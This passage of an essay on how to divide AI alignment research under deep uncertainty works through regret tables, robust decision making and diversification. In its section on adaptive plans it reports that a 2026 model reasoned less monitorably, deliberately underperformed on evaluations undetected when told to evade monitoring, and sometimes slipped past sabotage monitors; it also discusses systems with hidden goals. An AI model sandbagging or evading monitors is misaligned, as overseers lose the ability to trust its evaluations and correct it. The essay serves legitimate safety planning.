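| 1.5 times as productive | 51.11 | 30.71 | 0.00 |
| Productivity triples during the period | 77.93 | 62.49 | 0.00 |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87.37 | 77.08 | 0.00 |
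| Learning benefits from growing computing power | 59.22 | 35.23 | 0.00 |
| Some danger continues afterwards | 95.60 | 84.68 | 0.00 |
| Much danger continues afterwards | 99.98 | 99.25 | 0.00 |
| Half as productive but rising, and knowledge loses value | 96.71 | 94.46 | 0.00 |
| Capability spillover | 75.00 | 58.68 | 5.44 |
| Weak productivity, knowledge loses value, spillover | 98.64 | 98.06 | 0.24 |
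| Learning benefits from growing computing power, spillover | 59.22 | 36.18 | 5.90 |

Gan also tried budgets of 34.5 and 69.1 percent, and cases in which customers can't use the freed computing power. In the ten technologies without spillover, the regulator's uninformed choice of division was almost as good as the informed choice, and never more than 0.28 points worse.

Minimax regret makes little difference to the choice here. At the 11.5 percent budget, the same division is best, to two decimal places, in all ten technologies, so a regulator using expected value would also pick it, whatever probabilities they assigned to the technologies. The choice is harder in the example table because the ranking of oversight work and detection reverses between columns.

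### Why spillover matters more than productivity

Customers' losses depend on their share of the computing power and on when better models arrive. Without spillover, the productivity of safety research affects neither, so the regulator can choose from the same divisions in all ten technologies. Productivity changes how much good each division does but barely changes how they rank.

In the three spillover technologies, each unit of computing power spent on safety research advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. By Gan's formula, raising the safety share to 14.5 percent makes the takeoff period end about six days early. Customers get better models and the freed computing power sooner, so they lose less from the division than the budget allows. A regulator who knew there was spillover would use the rest of the budget for more safety research, but one who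 doesn't know can't risk it, because the larger safety share would exceed the budget if there were no spillover.

The 5.90 points thus come mainly from having to respect the budget in every technology. This standard is stricter than regret in the example table, where the benchmark is always an option the funder could have chosen without knowing the state. The direct harm from faster capability research is much smaller, since adding spillover to the baseline raises the probability of catastrophe under the chosen division by only 0.63 points.

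If the regulator could find out whether spillover exists, the largest regret at the 11.5 percent budget would fall from 5.90 points to zero. The regulator would keep the chosen division if there was no spillover and move to one with more safety research if there was some. Finding out whether safety research is weakly productive would leave the largest regret at 5.90 points. Even if the regulator learned that it wasn't, the last technology in the table would still be possible, and the regulator would still have to stay within the budget in case there was no spillover.

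Some spillover seems likely. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability. Its modelling assumes that a 25 percent safety share advances capability as much as an extra 5 percent for capability research would, which is the same one-fifth ratio. If this is roughly right, the near-zero regrets apply to the less realistic technologies.

The productivity of safety research matters a great deal for a different decision. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper with a closely related model, considers a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than a year. In its main scenario, the final model's hazard without any safety knowledge is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes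 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

The regulator with a service budget doesn't have this problem, because it reduces risk as far as the budget allows and never promises a particular level. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. That measurement is more urgent if the regulator has promised a particular level of risk.

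### Low regret with a high probability of catastrophe

When much danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen division has a regret of 0.00 but leaves a 99.25 percent probability of catastrophe. The regret is zero because no division on the grid that meets both limits does better, so a regulator who looked only at regret would find nothing wrong. It would be sensible to question the limits, since a larger service budget or a longer permitted delay might save more lives than any other division within the current limits.

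Measuring regret in percentage points also hides differences when catastrophe is nearly certain. In that row, doubling the chance of avoiding it would lower the probability of catastrophe by only 0.75 points, compared with about 42 points in the baseline row.

Gan points out that a regulator who measured regret by cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards over the period) might rank divisions differently. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. Converting the table's last two rows to cumulative hazard gives a regret of about 0.12 for the technology with weak productivity and about 0.09 for the other, whereas in percentage points the second regret is more than twenty times the first. Neither measure is obviously correct, although percentage points are easier to defend for someone who cares only about whether a catastrophe happens.

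### How far to trust the results

The hazards are assumed, and several of the assumptions are Gan's own. Gan assumes that half of the danger at full speed comes from using models and half from advancing to stronger ones, and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of capability development. The productivity of safety research is based on the AI Futures Project's figure of 40 percent for the risk that would remain under a system of independent risk assessments. Gan treats this figure as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. Repeating the calculations with different numerical methods gives close results but can't test the assumptions.

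Across 12 variations in the parameters, the largest regret without spillover rose no higher than 1.13 points, while the regret from spillover ranged from 7.2 to 10.7 points. Regret from spillover was therefore much larger in every variation, although the exact figures depended on the parameters.

Restricting the regulator to constant shares raises the probability of catastrophe about as much as ignorance of spillover does. With the baseline technology and shares that need not fall on the grid, the best constant division that takes extra computing power only from customers leaves a 57.7 percent probability of catastrophe. Changing the shares once, so that more of the safety research happens early, lowers this to 52.1 percent. The grid also raises the probability slightly. Its half-point spacing limits the regulator to a safety share of 14.5 percent when the budget would allow 14.77, which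 alone adds 0.37 points, more than the 0.28-point bound.

As always with minimax regret, the answer depends on which technologies are listed. None of the 13 makes safety research less than a quarter as productive as the baseline. If safety research were a tenth as productive and customers couldn't use the freed computing power, the best constant division would keep capability research at 50 percent, whereas the regulator's minimax regret choice would cut it to 41 percent. Productivity would then affect the preferred division, though catastrophe would be so likely that choosing the wrong division might add little regret in percentage points.

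The model contains one regulated laboratory and represents its rival only as a fixed deadline. It assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does, and that the laboratory has no interests of its own. An auditor would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which the AI Futures Project considers very difficult.

Gan, the paper's only author, had Anthropic's Claude work out and check the mathematics, program the calibration and simulations, and help edit the text. Gan reports having checked all of the output and takes responsibility for it. An independent replication would be more useful than further checks by Gan with the same tools.

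### From the amount of safety research to the choice of problems

In Gan's model, safety research is a single activity that produces one kind of knowledge, which lowers every hazard by the same proportion. The model can help decide how much safety research a laboratory should do, but not whether the researchers should work on oversight or on hidden-goal detection, because it has no state in which one of them helps and the other doesn't.

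The method does carry over. For each uncertainty, a funder can ask whether resolving it would change the allocation, which is the test for whether information has value. If researchers were half as productive as the invented example table assumes, whatever they worked on, every payoff and every regret would halve. The break-even probability would still be 0.4, and the minimax regret allocation would still be 60 researchers on oversight and 40 on detection. A study of alignment researchers' general productivity would therefore be useless for dividing them between these two directions, though it could matter a lot for deciding how many to hire.

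Uncertainty about a plan's cost can matter in the same way as spillover. In another invented case, a funder can pay 100 salaries and commits to the 60/40 split. Developers then unexpectedly pay half the cost of the oversight researchers, because their work improves products, so the plan uses only 70 salaries. The other 30 could have paid for more detection work, worth 2.4 points if hidden goals is correct. Unlike the regulator in the model, most funders could spend the money the following year.

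Neither the small regrets nor the finding that spillover matters more than productivity carries over to threat models. Both results depend on the best division being mostly the same across technologies, whereas the best division differs across threat models. In the example table, even the best split of the 100 researchers has a regret of 3.6 points in each state, out of a possible 10 or 8.

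## Robust decision making and plans that change with evidence

Expected value and minimax regret are both rules for choosing one option from a fixed list. In robust decision making (RDM), RAND's analysts start with a plan that somebody already favours and look for the futures in which it would fail.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe robust decision making (RDM) as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts normally predict the future and then work out what to do. People who disagree about the prediction can argue indefinitely, or one side can win and adopt a plan that fails when the prediction turns out wrong. An RDM analyst starts with the plans and asks what someone would have to believe to choose plan B over plan A.

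### The procedure

The work goes roughly in this order:

1. *Frame the decision.* The people who will make the decision, and others it affects, agree on what they are trying to achieve.
2. *List the parts.* Analysts write down the available actions, the uncertainties that nobody controls, the models that connect actions to results, and the measures of success.
3. *Run the plans.* A computer calculates how each candidate plan would do under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
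4. *Find the failures.* Analysts search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
5. *Revise.* The participants change the plan, or think of a new one, and run it through the same futures.
6. *Compare the trade-offs.* They decide how much extra cost or difficulty the added protection is worth.

In robust decision making, a model has to show what follows from each set of assumptions, but it doesn't have to predict what will happen. People who disagree about the assumptions can therefore use the same model.

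### A water plan and 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency is a wholesale water supplier in a part of Southern California that was changing quickly from farmland to city. Its 2005 plan aimed to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, but didn't consider climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency reexamine the plan.

RAND built a computer model and ran the plan up to 2030 in a sample of 200 cases, varying the future climate, the agency's success in meeting its own goals, the price of imported water and the use of water-saving technology. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

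The high costs occurred only when three of the six uncertain factors combined: precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, the amount soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan should do reasonably well. The managers could therefore discuss whether to protect against this combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

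RAND also tested an adaptive version of the plan. The agency would take the same first steps, compare projected supply with projected demand every five years, and act if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. This alone cut failures from about 120 to about 30. A fixed plan with every near-term improvement that RAND considered would have eliminated almost all of them, but it was the hardest to carry out. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and extra storage of surplus water for dry years. That plan failed in 25 cases.

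These results come from a model and don't show that the region ended up with enough water. RAND also lacked good cost data, so it ranked the plans by how difficult they would be to implement. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of RDM, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out that nobody has yet been able to observe the long-run results of decisions made this way. Existing evaluations look at how decision makers use and perceive the tools. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped build agreement on the water plan, even among people who doubted climate change, which might also be valuable in a field that can't agree on p.

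### A floor for the example table

A funder applying the procedure to research directions needs a standard for failure. Suppose it wants at least 4 points in each state of the example table. Economists call this search for a good-enough option *satisficing*. The table below also includes the 60/40 split of the 100 researchers between oversight and detection, which minimises the largest regret, and an even split. All the payoffs are illustrative.

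| Plan | Visible failures | Hidden goals | Floor of 4 | Floor of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight work | 10 | 2 | Fails | Fails |
| Hidden-goal detection | 1 | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| General tools | 5 | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| 60/40 split | 6.4 | 4.4 | Passes | Fails |
| Even split | 5.5 | 5 | Passes | Passes |

Raising the floor by half a point rules out the 60/40 split. At a floor of 2, the funder could put everyone on oversight work. At 4, it could put anywhere from 34 to 66 people there and the rest on detection. At 5, the range shrinks to between 45 and 50. The highest worst-case payoff that any division can reach is 5.2, so a funder who sets the floor as high as possible ends up with the maximin answer.

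The water agency could get its standard from its budget, but it is harder to say where a floor of 4 points would come from. A funder might start from the highest risk it would tolerate, but that can give a very different result. In an invented case, the probability of catastrophe without the new researchers is 30 percent if visible failures is correct and 20 percent if hidden goals is correct, and the funder wants it no higher than 22 percent in either state. A plan must then lower the probability by at least 8 points under visible failures and need not lower it under hidden goals. Oversight work alone passes, while general tools and both splits fail.

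RAND's analysts often define good performance as low regret. Robalino and Lempert did so in 2000, when they compared carbon taxes with subsidies for new energy technology across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. In the example table, the 60/40 split meets a regret limit of 4 points because its regret is 3.6 in both states. The even split, at 4.5, and general tools, at 5, exceed the limit. Under the floor of 4.5, the 60/40 split failed and the other two passed.

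A floor also lowers expected value. At p = 0.5, putting everyone on oversight work has an expected value of 6 points. The best division between oversight and detection that meets a floor of 4 points puts 66 people on oversight and has an expected value of 5.49, about half a point less.

### Testing the payoffs

Two futures are very few for an RDM analysis, and the payoffs in the example table are at least as uncertain as p. We can therefore let the value of oversight work range from 6 to 12 points under visible failures, and the value of detection from 4 to 10 under hidden goals, with every other entry unchanged. Here are eight of the resulting futures, again with illustrative numbers.

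| Future | 60/40 split | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures, oversight worth 6 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Visible failures, oversight worth 8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Visible failures, oversight worth 10 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Visible failures, oversight worth 12 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Hidden goals, detection worth 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Hidden goals, detection worth 6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Hidden goals, detection worth 8 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
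| Hidden goals, detection worth 10 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

With a floor of 4, each split fails in two futures. The 60/40 split fails when "hidden goals" is correct and detection is worth less than 7 points. The even split fails when "hidden goals" is correct and detection is worth less than 6 points, or when "visible failures" is correct and oversight is worth less than 7.

The next step is to look for a plan without these weaknesses. One such plan puts 25 people on oversight, 25 on detection and 50 on general tools. It yields at least 4 points in each of the eight futures. With the original payoffs, it yields 5.25 points under visible failures and 5 under hidden goals, so it scores a quarter of a point less than the even split in one state.

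With the original payoffs, a funder who could divide effort had no reason to put any into general tools. They become useful once the specialist directions might deliver less than expected. This result assumes that general tools are worth exactly 5 points whatever happens, which is generous for methods that nobody has tested on dangerous systems. A fair analysis would vary the payoffs of general tools too.

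### Plans that change with evidence

The biggest improvement to the water plan came from agreeing to check it every five years. An adaptive plan like this includes commitments to make now, measurements to watch, and actions that the participants agree on in advance. Agreeing in advance matters because people who have spent years on a project can usually find a reason to dismiss a disappointing measurement.

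The trigger for a move has to be specific for the same reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends tying triggers to things people can observe. Its examples include AI systems becoming able to complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event would be a reason to revise plans that assume there is plenty of time left.

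Research that relies on a model's written reasoning is a natural candidate for an adaptive plan in alignment. Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of hidden goals. This method is convenient, but it works only while the text reveals what the model is doing. Gizmodo reports that a mid-2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, already described the method as valuable but "fragile".

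Suppose a funder has adopted the even split, and that its 50 detection researchers can either read written reasoning or study the network's internal computation. If all 100 researchers did the first, it would be worth 8 points under hidden goals while the reasoning stays readable and 4 if it stops being readable. Studying internal computation would be worth 6 in both cases. The whole plan, including the 50 oversight researchers, then has these illustrative payoffs under hidden goals:

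| What the 50 detection researchers do | Reasoning stays readable | Reasoning stops being readable |
|---|---|---|
| Read written reasoning throughout | 5 | 3 |
| Study internal computation throughout | 4 | 4 |
| Read written reasoning, then switch | 5 | 4 − t |

Here t is the share of the project completed before the switch. The formula assumes the early work keeps only its lower value, because findings about readable models carry over poorly to unreadable ones. If researchers switch a quarter of the way through, the adaptive plan is worth 3.75 points. This is a quarter of a point less than studying internal computation from the start, but the adaptive plan gains a full point if the reasoning stays readable.

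The measurement came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

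Whether this would have triggered the switch depends on what the funder had written down. If the trigger were a model controlling its written reasoning in more than half of tests, the researchers would switch, because that figure rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra, according to the trade publication Forkast. They would also switch if the trigger were a model evading monitors when told to.

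They would stay where they are if the trigger were a model evading monitors without being told to, since OpenAI's findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade them. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. That is good news, though less so if those monitors relied on reading the reasoning.

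A trigger based on ability seems better. If the hidden goals account is right, monitors are likely to miss a system that evades them without being told to. The disadvantage is that the funder might redirect 40 or 50 people because of a skill that no model ever misuses. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning, which is roughly the shift this plan makes.

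Other people proposed responses only after the measurement. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Competitors would have to agree to that standard after some of them may already have invested in the new design. It would have been easier to negotiate in 2025, when nobody knew who would lose from it.

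### Late evidence and slow training

The water agency can wait five years between reviews of its plan because shortages build up slowly. A funder can adapt to visible failures in a similar way, at least until the systems become too complicated for people to repair. Adaptive plans are much less suited to hidden goals. A system that behaves well until nobody can correct it may give no clear warning before then, and a funder who waits for one will have t close to 1.

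Even an early warning depends on someone taking the measurement and publishing it. OpenAI published its overview on the day it released Astra, so an outside group that relied on the overview could not have acted before the release. In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, a proposal for a project to apply RDM to AI, Drescher (2026) notes that a good warning sign must be sensitive and specific and still leave time to react. Where everyone has an incentive to keep information secret, the sign may appear only when it is already time to act.

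Another problem is that someone who has spent three years reading transcripts can't quickly become an expert in the internal computation of neural networks. If retraining takes half the project, t is at least 0.5 and the adaptive plan is worth at most 3.5 points when the reasoning stops being readable.

The funder can reduce the delay by paying for some researchers to learn the second skill early. Suppose 10 of the 50 detection researchers study internal computation from the start and can later train the other 40. If the reasoning stays readable, this lowers the payoff by 0.2 points, because those ten are doing less valuable work. If it doesn't, the plan is worth 4 − 0.8t. If the ten trainers cut t from 0.5 to 0.25, the payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.8. This trade is reasonable if the two outcomes are about equally likely, but poor if the reasoning is nearly certain to stay readable.

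That last judgement is about probability, which RDM was supposed to let the funder avoid.

### Hidden probabilities

The first of Mogensen and Thorstad's two challenges is that RDM may implicitly rely on probabilities. A robust plan does well in a wide range of futures. To say that one plan does well in more futures than another, an analyst has to measure the size of a set of futures, and such a measure behaves very much like a probability.

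Counting the futures in which a plan fails amounts to giving each future an equal probability, so the result depends on which futures are listed, as it does with equal weights on threat models. Each split fails in two of the eight futures above. If an analyst adds a future in which hidden goals is correct and detection is worth 6.5 points, the 60/40 split fails in three of nine and the even split still fails in two. If the analyst instead adds one in which visible failures is correct and oversight is worth 6.5 points, the even split looks worse. The water plan's count of 120 failures in 200 cases also depends on which cases are included.

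Mogensen and Thorstad find the same idea in the method's precursors. Martin Starr's 1966 *domain criterion* chooses the option that is best under the largest number of probability assignments, and it explicitly weights all the assignments equally. A robustness measure that three other researchers proposed in 1972 is mathematically equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability and scoring acceptable outcomes 1 and unacceptable ones 0.

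If a funder replaces the list of futures with a set of probabilities and prefers the plan that is good enough under most of them, the probabilities need weights, and averaging with those weights gives a single probability. For example, if the funder thinks p is either 0.3 or 0.6 and weights the two equally, the average is 0.45, which favours oversight work. Savage objected to probabilities of probabilities for this reason.

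Mogensen and Thorstad reply on RDM's behalf that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is correct. Joyce and other defenders of imprecise probability deny that exactly one is. For them the whole set represents the person's opinion, so the weights don't express how likely each member is to be right, and there is nothing to average.

Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this reply will persuade. They note that writers on RDM often describe the probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also doesn't work for the more common kind of RDM analysis, which counts futures rather than probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. They think the objection is harder to escape in that case.

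A funder can avoid counting futures by requiring a plan to pass in every one, as with the floor of 4, but then a single future can rule out every plan. If the list includes Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, in which no direction lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 points, every plan fails. The funder would have to drop that scenario or give it a lower floor.

The challenge therefore seems right about ranking plans by how often they fail, but it does not apply to searching for the conditions under which they fail. The 60/40 split falls below 4 points if the hidden goals hypothesis is correct and detection is worth less than 7, regardless of how many futures are listed. Two researchers with different probabilities can both use that finding, although they may disagree about what to do next.

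### Why accept good enough?

The other challenge is to justify the floor, since a funder can care about robustness without satisficing, or settling for good enough. Starr's criterion, for example, looks for the option that is *best* under the most probability assignments.

Writers on RDM sometimes appeal to the economist Herbert Simon, who described people saving effort by searching through options one at a time and stopping at the first satisfactory one. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that saving effort in a search can't justify using a minimum standard to compare plans that have already been identified.

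The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that a person may accept a good outcome even when a better one requires no extra sacrifice. With the original payoffs in the example table, his view would let a funder choose general tools over an even split, even though the split does at least as well in both states. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this result by treating the floor as a minimum requirement, so the funder can still reject a plan that meets it if another plan is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

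Their own defence of satisficing comes from voting theory. If each probability in a range is treated as a voter, Starr's criterion is like an election in which everyone votes for a single favourite. Suppose 60 percent of the voters favour oversight work and 40 percent favour detection. If someone divides oversight into two similar programmes and each gets 30 percent, detection wins with the same 40 percent it had before. This is a serious defect because research programmes can be divided almost without limit.

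*Approval voting* lets each voter approve every acceptable option. Someone who approves of one oversight programme will probably approve of a very similar one too, so dividing a programme in two does not hurt its chances. Satisficing works the same way, with probabilities in place of voters. It chooses the plan that meets the minimum standard under the most probabilities.

This protection requires the floor to stay fixed when the list of options changes. A regret limit shifts with the list because regret is measured against the best available option. The speculative project that upset the minimax regret choice is worth 12 points under visible failures, so adding it raises the regret of the 60/40 split in that scenario from 3.6 to 5.6. No division between oversight and detection, including the 60/40 split, then meets a regret limit of 4 points. Adding the project doesn't change which existing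 plans meet an absolute floor of 4 points. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute floor, contrary to RAND's usual practice.

They add that an outcome can be catastrophic without involving regret. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, that would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. RAND defends regret on the grounds that decision makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight, which seems a weak consideration when the payoffs are changes in the probability of catastrophe.

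The voting argument shows at most that approving is better than naming a favourite. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that other voting methods need no floor and might be better than both, and they call this the strongest obstacle to their defence.

A floor also ignores how much better or worse one plan is than another. With a floor of 4, the funder must reject the plan that starts with reading written reasoning and switches a quarter of the way through, because it yields 3.75 points in the bad case. Studying internal computation throughout yields exactly 4, so it passes. But the rejected plan is a full point better if reasoning stays readable. Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe has little reason to give up that point to gain a quarter point in the bad case and meet an arbitrary floor. It makes more sense to use the floor to flag plans for a closer look, and to make the final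 choice by comparing gains and losses.

### Proposals for AI, and the missing model

Several writers have suggested methods of this kind for AI policy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) advises governments to imagine a broad set of AI crises and list the capabilities they would need in each. Because no budget could cover the whole list, the paper gives priority to capabilities that are valuable in many futures and to cheap protection against the worst ones. It names RDM as one way to choose, and recommends that governments repeat the exercise whenever conditions reach a signpost they agreed on earlier. The ten early specialists in internal computation are an example of cheap protection.

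Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a related proposal without the computer runs. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to act later. Like other adaptive plans, this one works only if governments recognise the need to act while acting can still help.

Lempert (2025), of RAND, makes the most general recent case for robust decision making in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. The paper is about the rapid growth of human activity since about 1950 and its effects on the planet. Lempert argues that experts who present predictions under such conditions can undermine public trust, and that they should use several models, expect to learn, and work out robust solutions together with the people affected. Alignment researchers could apply the advice about models directly by using several threat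 models.

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of how to divide alignment research. In June 2026, Drescher knew of no one doing this kind of computer modelling even for AI governance, and proposed starting with open-source software that think tanks could adapt. Drescher also mentions a risk that organisations using the same base model would make the same mistakes.

An analysis for alignment would need a model with at least five parts:

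- how effort in each direction turns into working methods over time
- whether developers adopt those methods
- how much each method lowers the probability of catastrophe under each threat model
- what measurements would show under each threat model, and when
- how long researchers take to change direction

If each of the five parts had one uncertain input with four possible values, there would be 1,024 combinations for every plan, which an ordinary laptop could handle. Gan's model of a laboratory's computing power covers some of these parts, including the growth of safety knowledge and a deadline, but it includes only one kind of safety research.

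The fourth part is the hardest because an adaptive plan is only as good as its measurements, and researchers disagree about what a system with a hidden goal would show in a test. Analysts could include each answer as an alternative assumption, but that wouldn't correct a mistake shared by every version of the model, such as leaving out a threat that nobody has thought of.

The fifth part would be a good place to start, because it doesn't require agreement about threat models. Laboratories and funders could find out now how long it takes a researcher who reads transcripts to become useful at studying a network's internals. If it takes two years, a plan that relies on switching after the warning needs that warning at least two years before the work on internals is needed.

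## When a field should spread its effort

If it takes two years to retrain a researcher, the field has to keep people working in several directions before anyone knows which of them will matter. Some researchers go further and recommend spreading effort as a general policy. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, pointed out that nobody knows the design, algorithms or objectives of future AI systems, so she wanted research teams to start from different assumptions. Some of their work would turn out to be useless, but the variety would raise the chance that at least one team was right.

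Supporters of this idea also compare the field to an investor who spreads her money over many companies. The comparison has a serious weakness, because investors diversify mainly to reduce the variance of their returns and will accept a lower average return to do so. Alignment researchers want to minimize the probability of catastrophe, and for that goal a reliable reduction is no better than an uncertain one with the same average.

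### The comparison with investment

Most people with $100,000 in savings would turn down a coin toss that either doubled the money or took all of it, because losing their savings would hurt more than doubling them would help. Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that philanthropists face no comparable penalty for failing to do any good. He thought they should therefore be willing to risk failure for a large enough chance of doing a great deal of good.

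The example table shows how much an investor's caution would lower the average result. At p = 0.5, putting all 100 researchers on oversight work yields either 10 points or 2, for an average of 6. An even split between oversight and detection yields either 5.5 or 5, for an average of 5.25. Many investors would give up three quarters of a point for such steady returns. For the field, though, that difference is extra probability of catastrophe, and it is hard to see why anyone whose life was at stake would accept it.

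Karnofsky gives one reason for a funder to care about variance. A funder that backs a single long shot may never have a successful grant, even if all its decisions were good, and then no one can judge its record. With ten very different causes, it can expect a success or two. If each had an independent 20 percent chance, all ten would fail only about 11 percent of the time, so ten failures would suggest that the funder's judgement was poor. Karnofsky thinks this benefit is limited, because ten is a small number of bets and the same people choose them all. The benefit is even smaller in alignment, where nobody may ever learn whether a piece of work prevented a catastrophe.

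So the objection to the investment comparison is right about variance. It leaves open whether spreading effort can raise the expected payoff itself.

### Diminishing returns

When payoffs are proportional to effort, no mixture of directions can have a higher expected value than the best single direction. If a direction's payoff instead grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, 25 researchers achieve half as much as 100 would. A direction that would have expected value v with all the researchers working on it has expected value v√s with a share s of them.

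The field should keep moving people to wherever one more person adds the most, until one more person would add the same everywhere. That amount is proportional to v/√s, so it is equal across directions when √s is proportional to v. Each direction's share should therefore be proportional to v².

At p = 0.5, the expected values are 6 for oversight work, 4.5 for detection and 5 for general tools. Dividing the researchers in proportion to the squares of these values (36, 20.25 and 25) puts about 44 percent on oversight, 25 percent on detection and 31 percent on general tools. The total expected payoff is then 9 points, compared with 6 if everyone works on oversight. The calculation probably overstates this gain, because its square-root curve implies that the first person in each direction achieves a tenth of what a hundred people would, and because it assumes that the three directions never duplicate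 each other's benefits.

Diminishing returns are a reason to spread effort even if the field is neither cautious nor uncertain. If the field were certain that the visible failures model was correct, the same formula would still put about 20 percent of the researchers on general tools and 1 percent on detection. A field that funded only its top-ranked direction would never choose general tools, but with diminishing returns they always get a share.

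How widely a field should spread its effort depends on how quickly returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. He called this an intuition, and it was about whole causes. The table applies his figure and three others to the example, with p = 0.5. All the shares are illustrative.

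| What ten times the effort achieves | Oversight work | Hidden-goal detection | General tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much (proportional) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.9 times as much | 82% | 5% | 13% |
| 3.2 times as much (square root) | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Twice as much (Karnofsky's guess) | 41% | 27% | 32% |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so a field that is sure its returns diminish steeply doesn't need to know exactly how steeply. Knowing whether returns are close to proportional matters far more.

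Diminishing returns also reduce the expected losses from disagreements about p. With square-root payoffs, the researcher who puts p at 0.2 no longer wants everyone on detection. She wants 53 percent on detection and 16 percent on oversight, while the researcher who puts p at 0.7 wants 10 percent on detection and 62 percent on oversight. Both want about 30 percent on general tools. If the field used the shares for p = 0.5, the first researcher would expect to lose about 0.6 points compared with her own plan, and the second about 0.2. Under proportional payoffs, each expected to lose 1.8 points from the 60/40 split that minimax regret produced.

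These shares describe the field's total effort, including people already working in it. Suppose 100 researchers are already at work, 80 on oversight and 10 each on detection and general tools, and a funder can add 100 more. If the square-root curve applies to all 200, the field should end up with about 89 people on oversight, 50 on detection and 61 on general tools. Only about 9 of the new researchers should go to oversight, even though the funder considers it the most valuable direction.

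### When one success is enough

Krakovna's argument doesn't mention diminishing returns. It relies on the idea that the field may need only one team to be right.

Suppose one working method would prevent the catastrophe and a second would add nothing. Suppose also that an approach has a 30 percent chance of producing such a method if it gets the whole budget, and a 20 percent chance if it gets half. If the field funds two approaches equally and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20 percent.

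Let ρ be the correlation between the two outcomes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The chance that at least one approach works is then 0.36 − 0.16ρ. Spreading beats the single approach's 30 percent chance of success only if ρ is below 0.375.

At the threshold of ρ = 0.375, the second approach has a 12.5 percent chance of working when the first has failed, compared with 20 percent overall. Few people have intuitions about correlations, so a field deciding whether to fund a second approach could instead ask its researchers how likely that approach would be to work if they learned that the first had failed.

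The figures also assume some diminishing returns, because half the budget gives two thirds of the chance of success. If it gave only half the chance, each approach would have a 15 percent chance, and two independent ones would reach 27.75 percent. That is less than the 30 percent from putting the whole budget into one approach, because sometimes both would work and the field would have paid for one of them needlessly. Even when the field needs only one success, then, spreading is justified only if the first approach has a problem that more money can't fix.

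A false assumption is that kind of problem. Suppose each approach depends on an assumption with a 40 percent chance of being true. If the assumption is true, a full-size team succeeds 75 percent of the time and a half-size team 50 percent. If it is false, a team of any size fails. The overall chances of success are still 30 and 20 percent, but the benefit of a second team now depends on which assumption its approach relies on.

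| Use of the budget | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|
| One full-size team | 30% |
| Two half-size teams with the same assumption | 30% |
| Two half-size teams with unrelated assumptions | 36% |
| Two half-size teams with assumptions that can't both be true | 40% |

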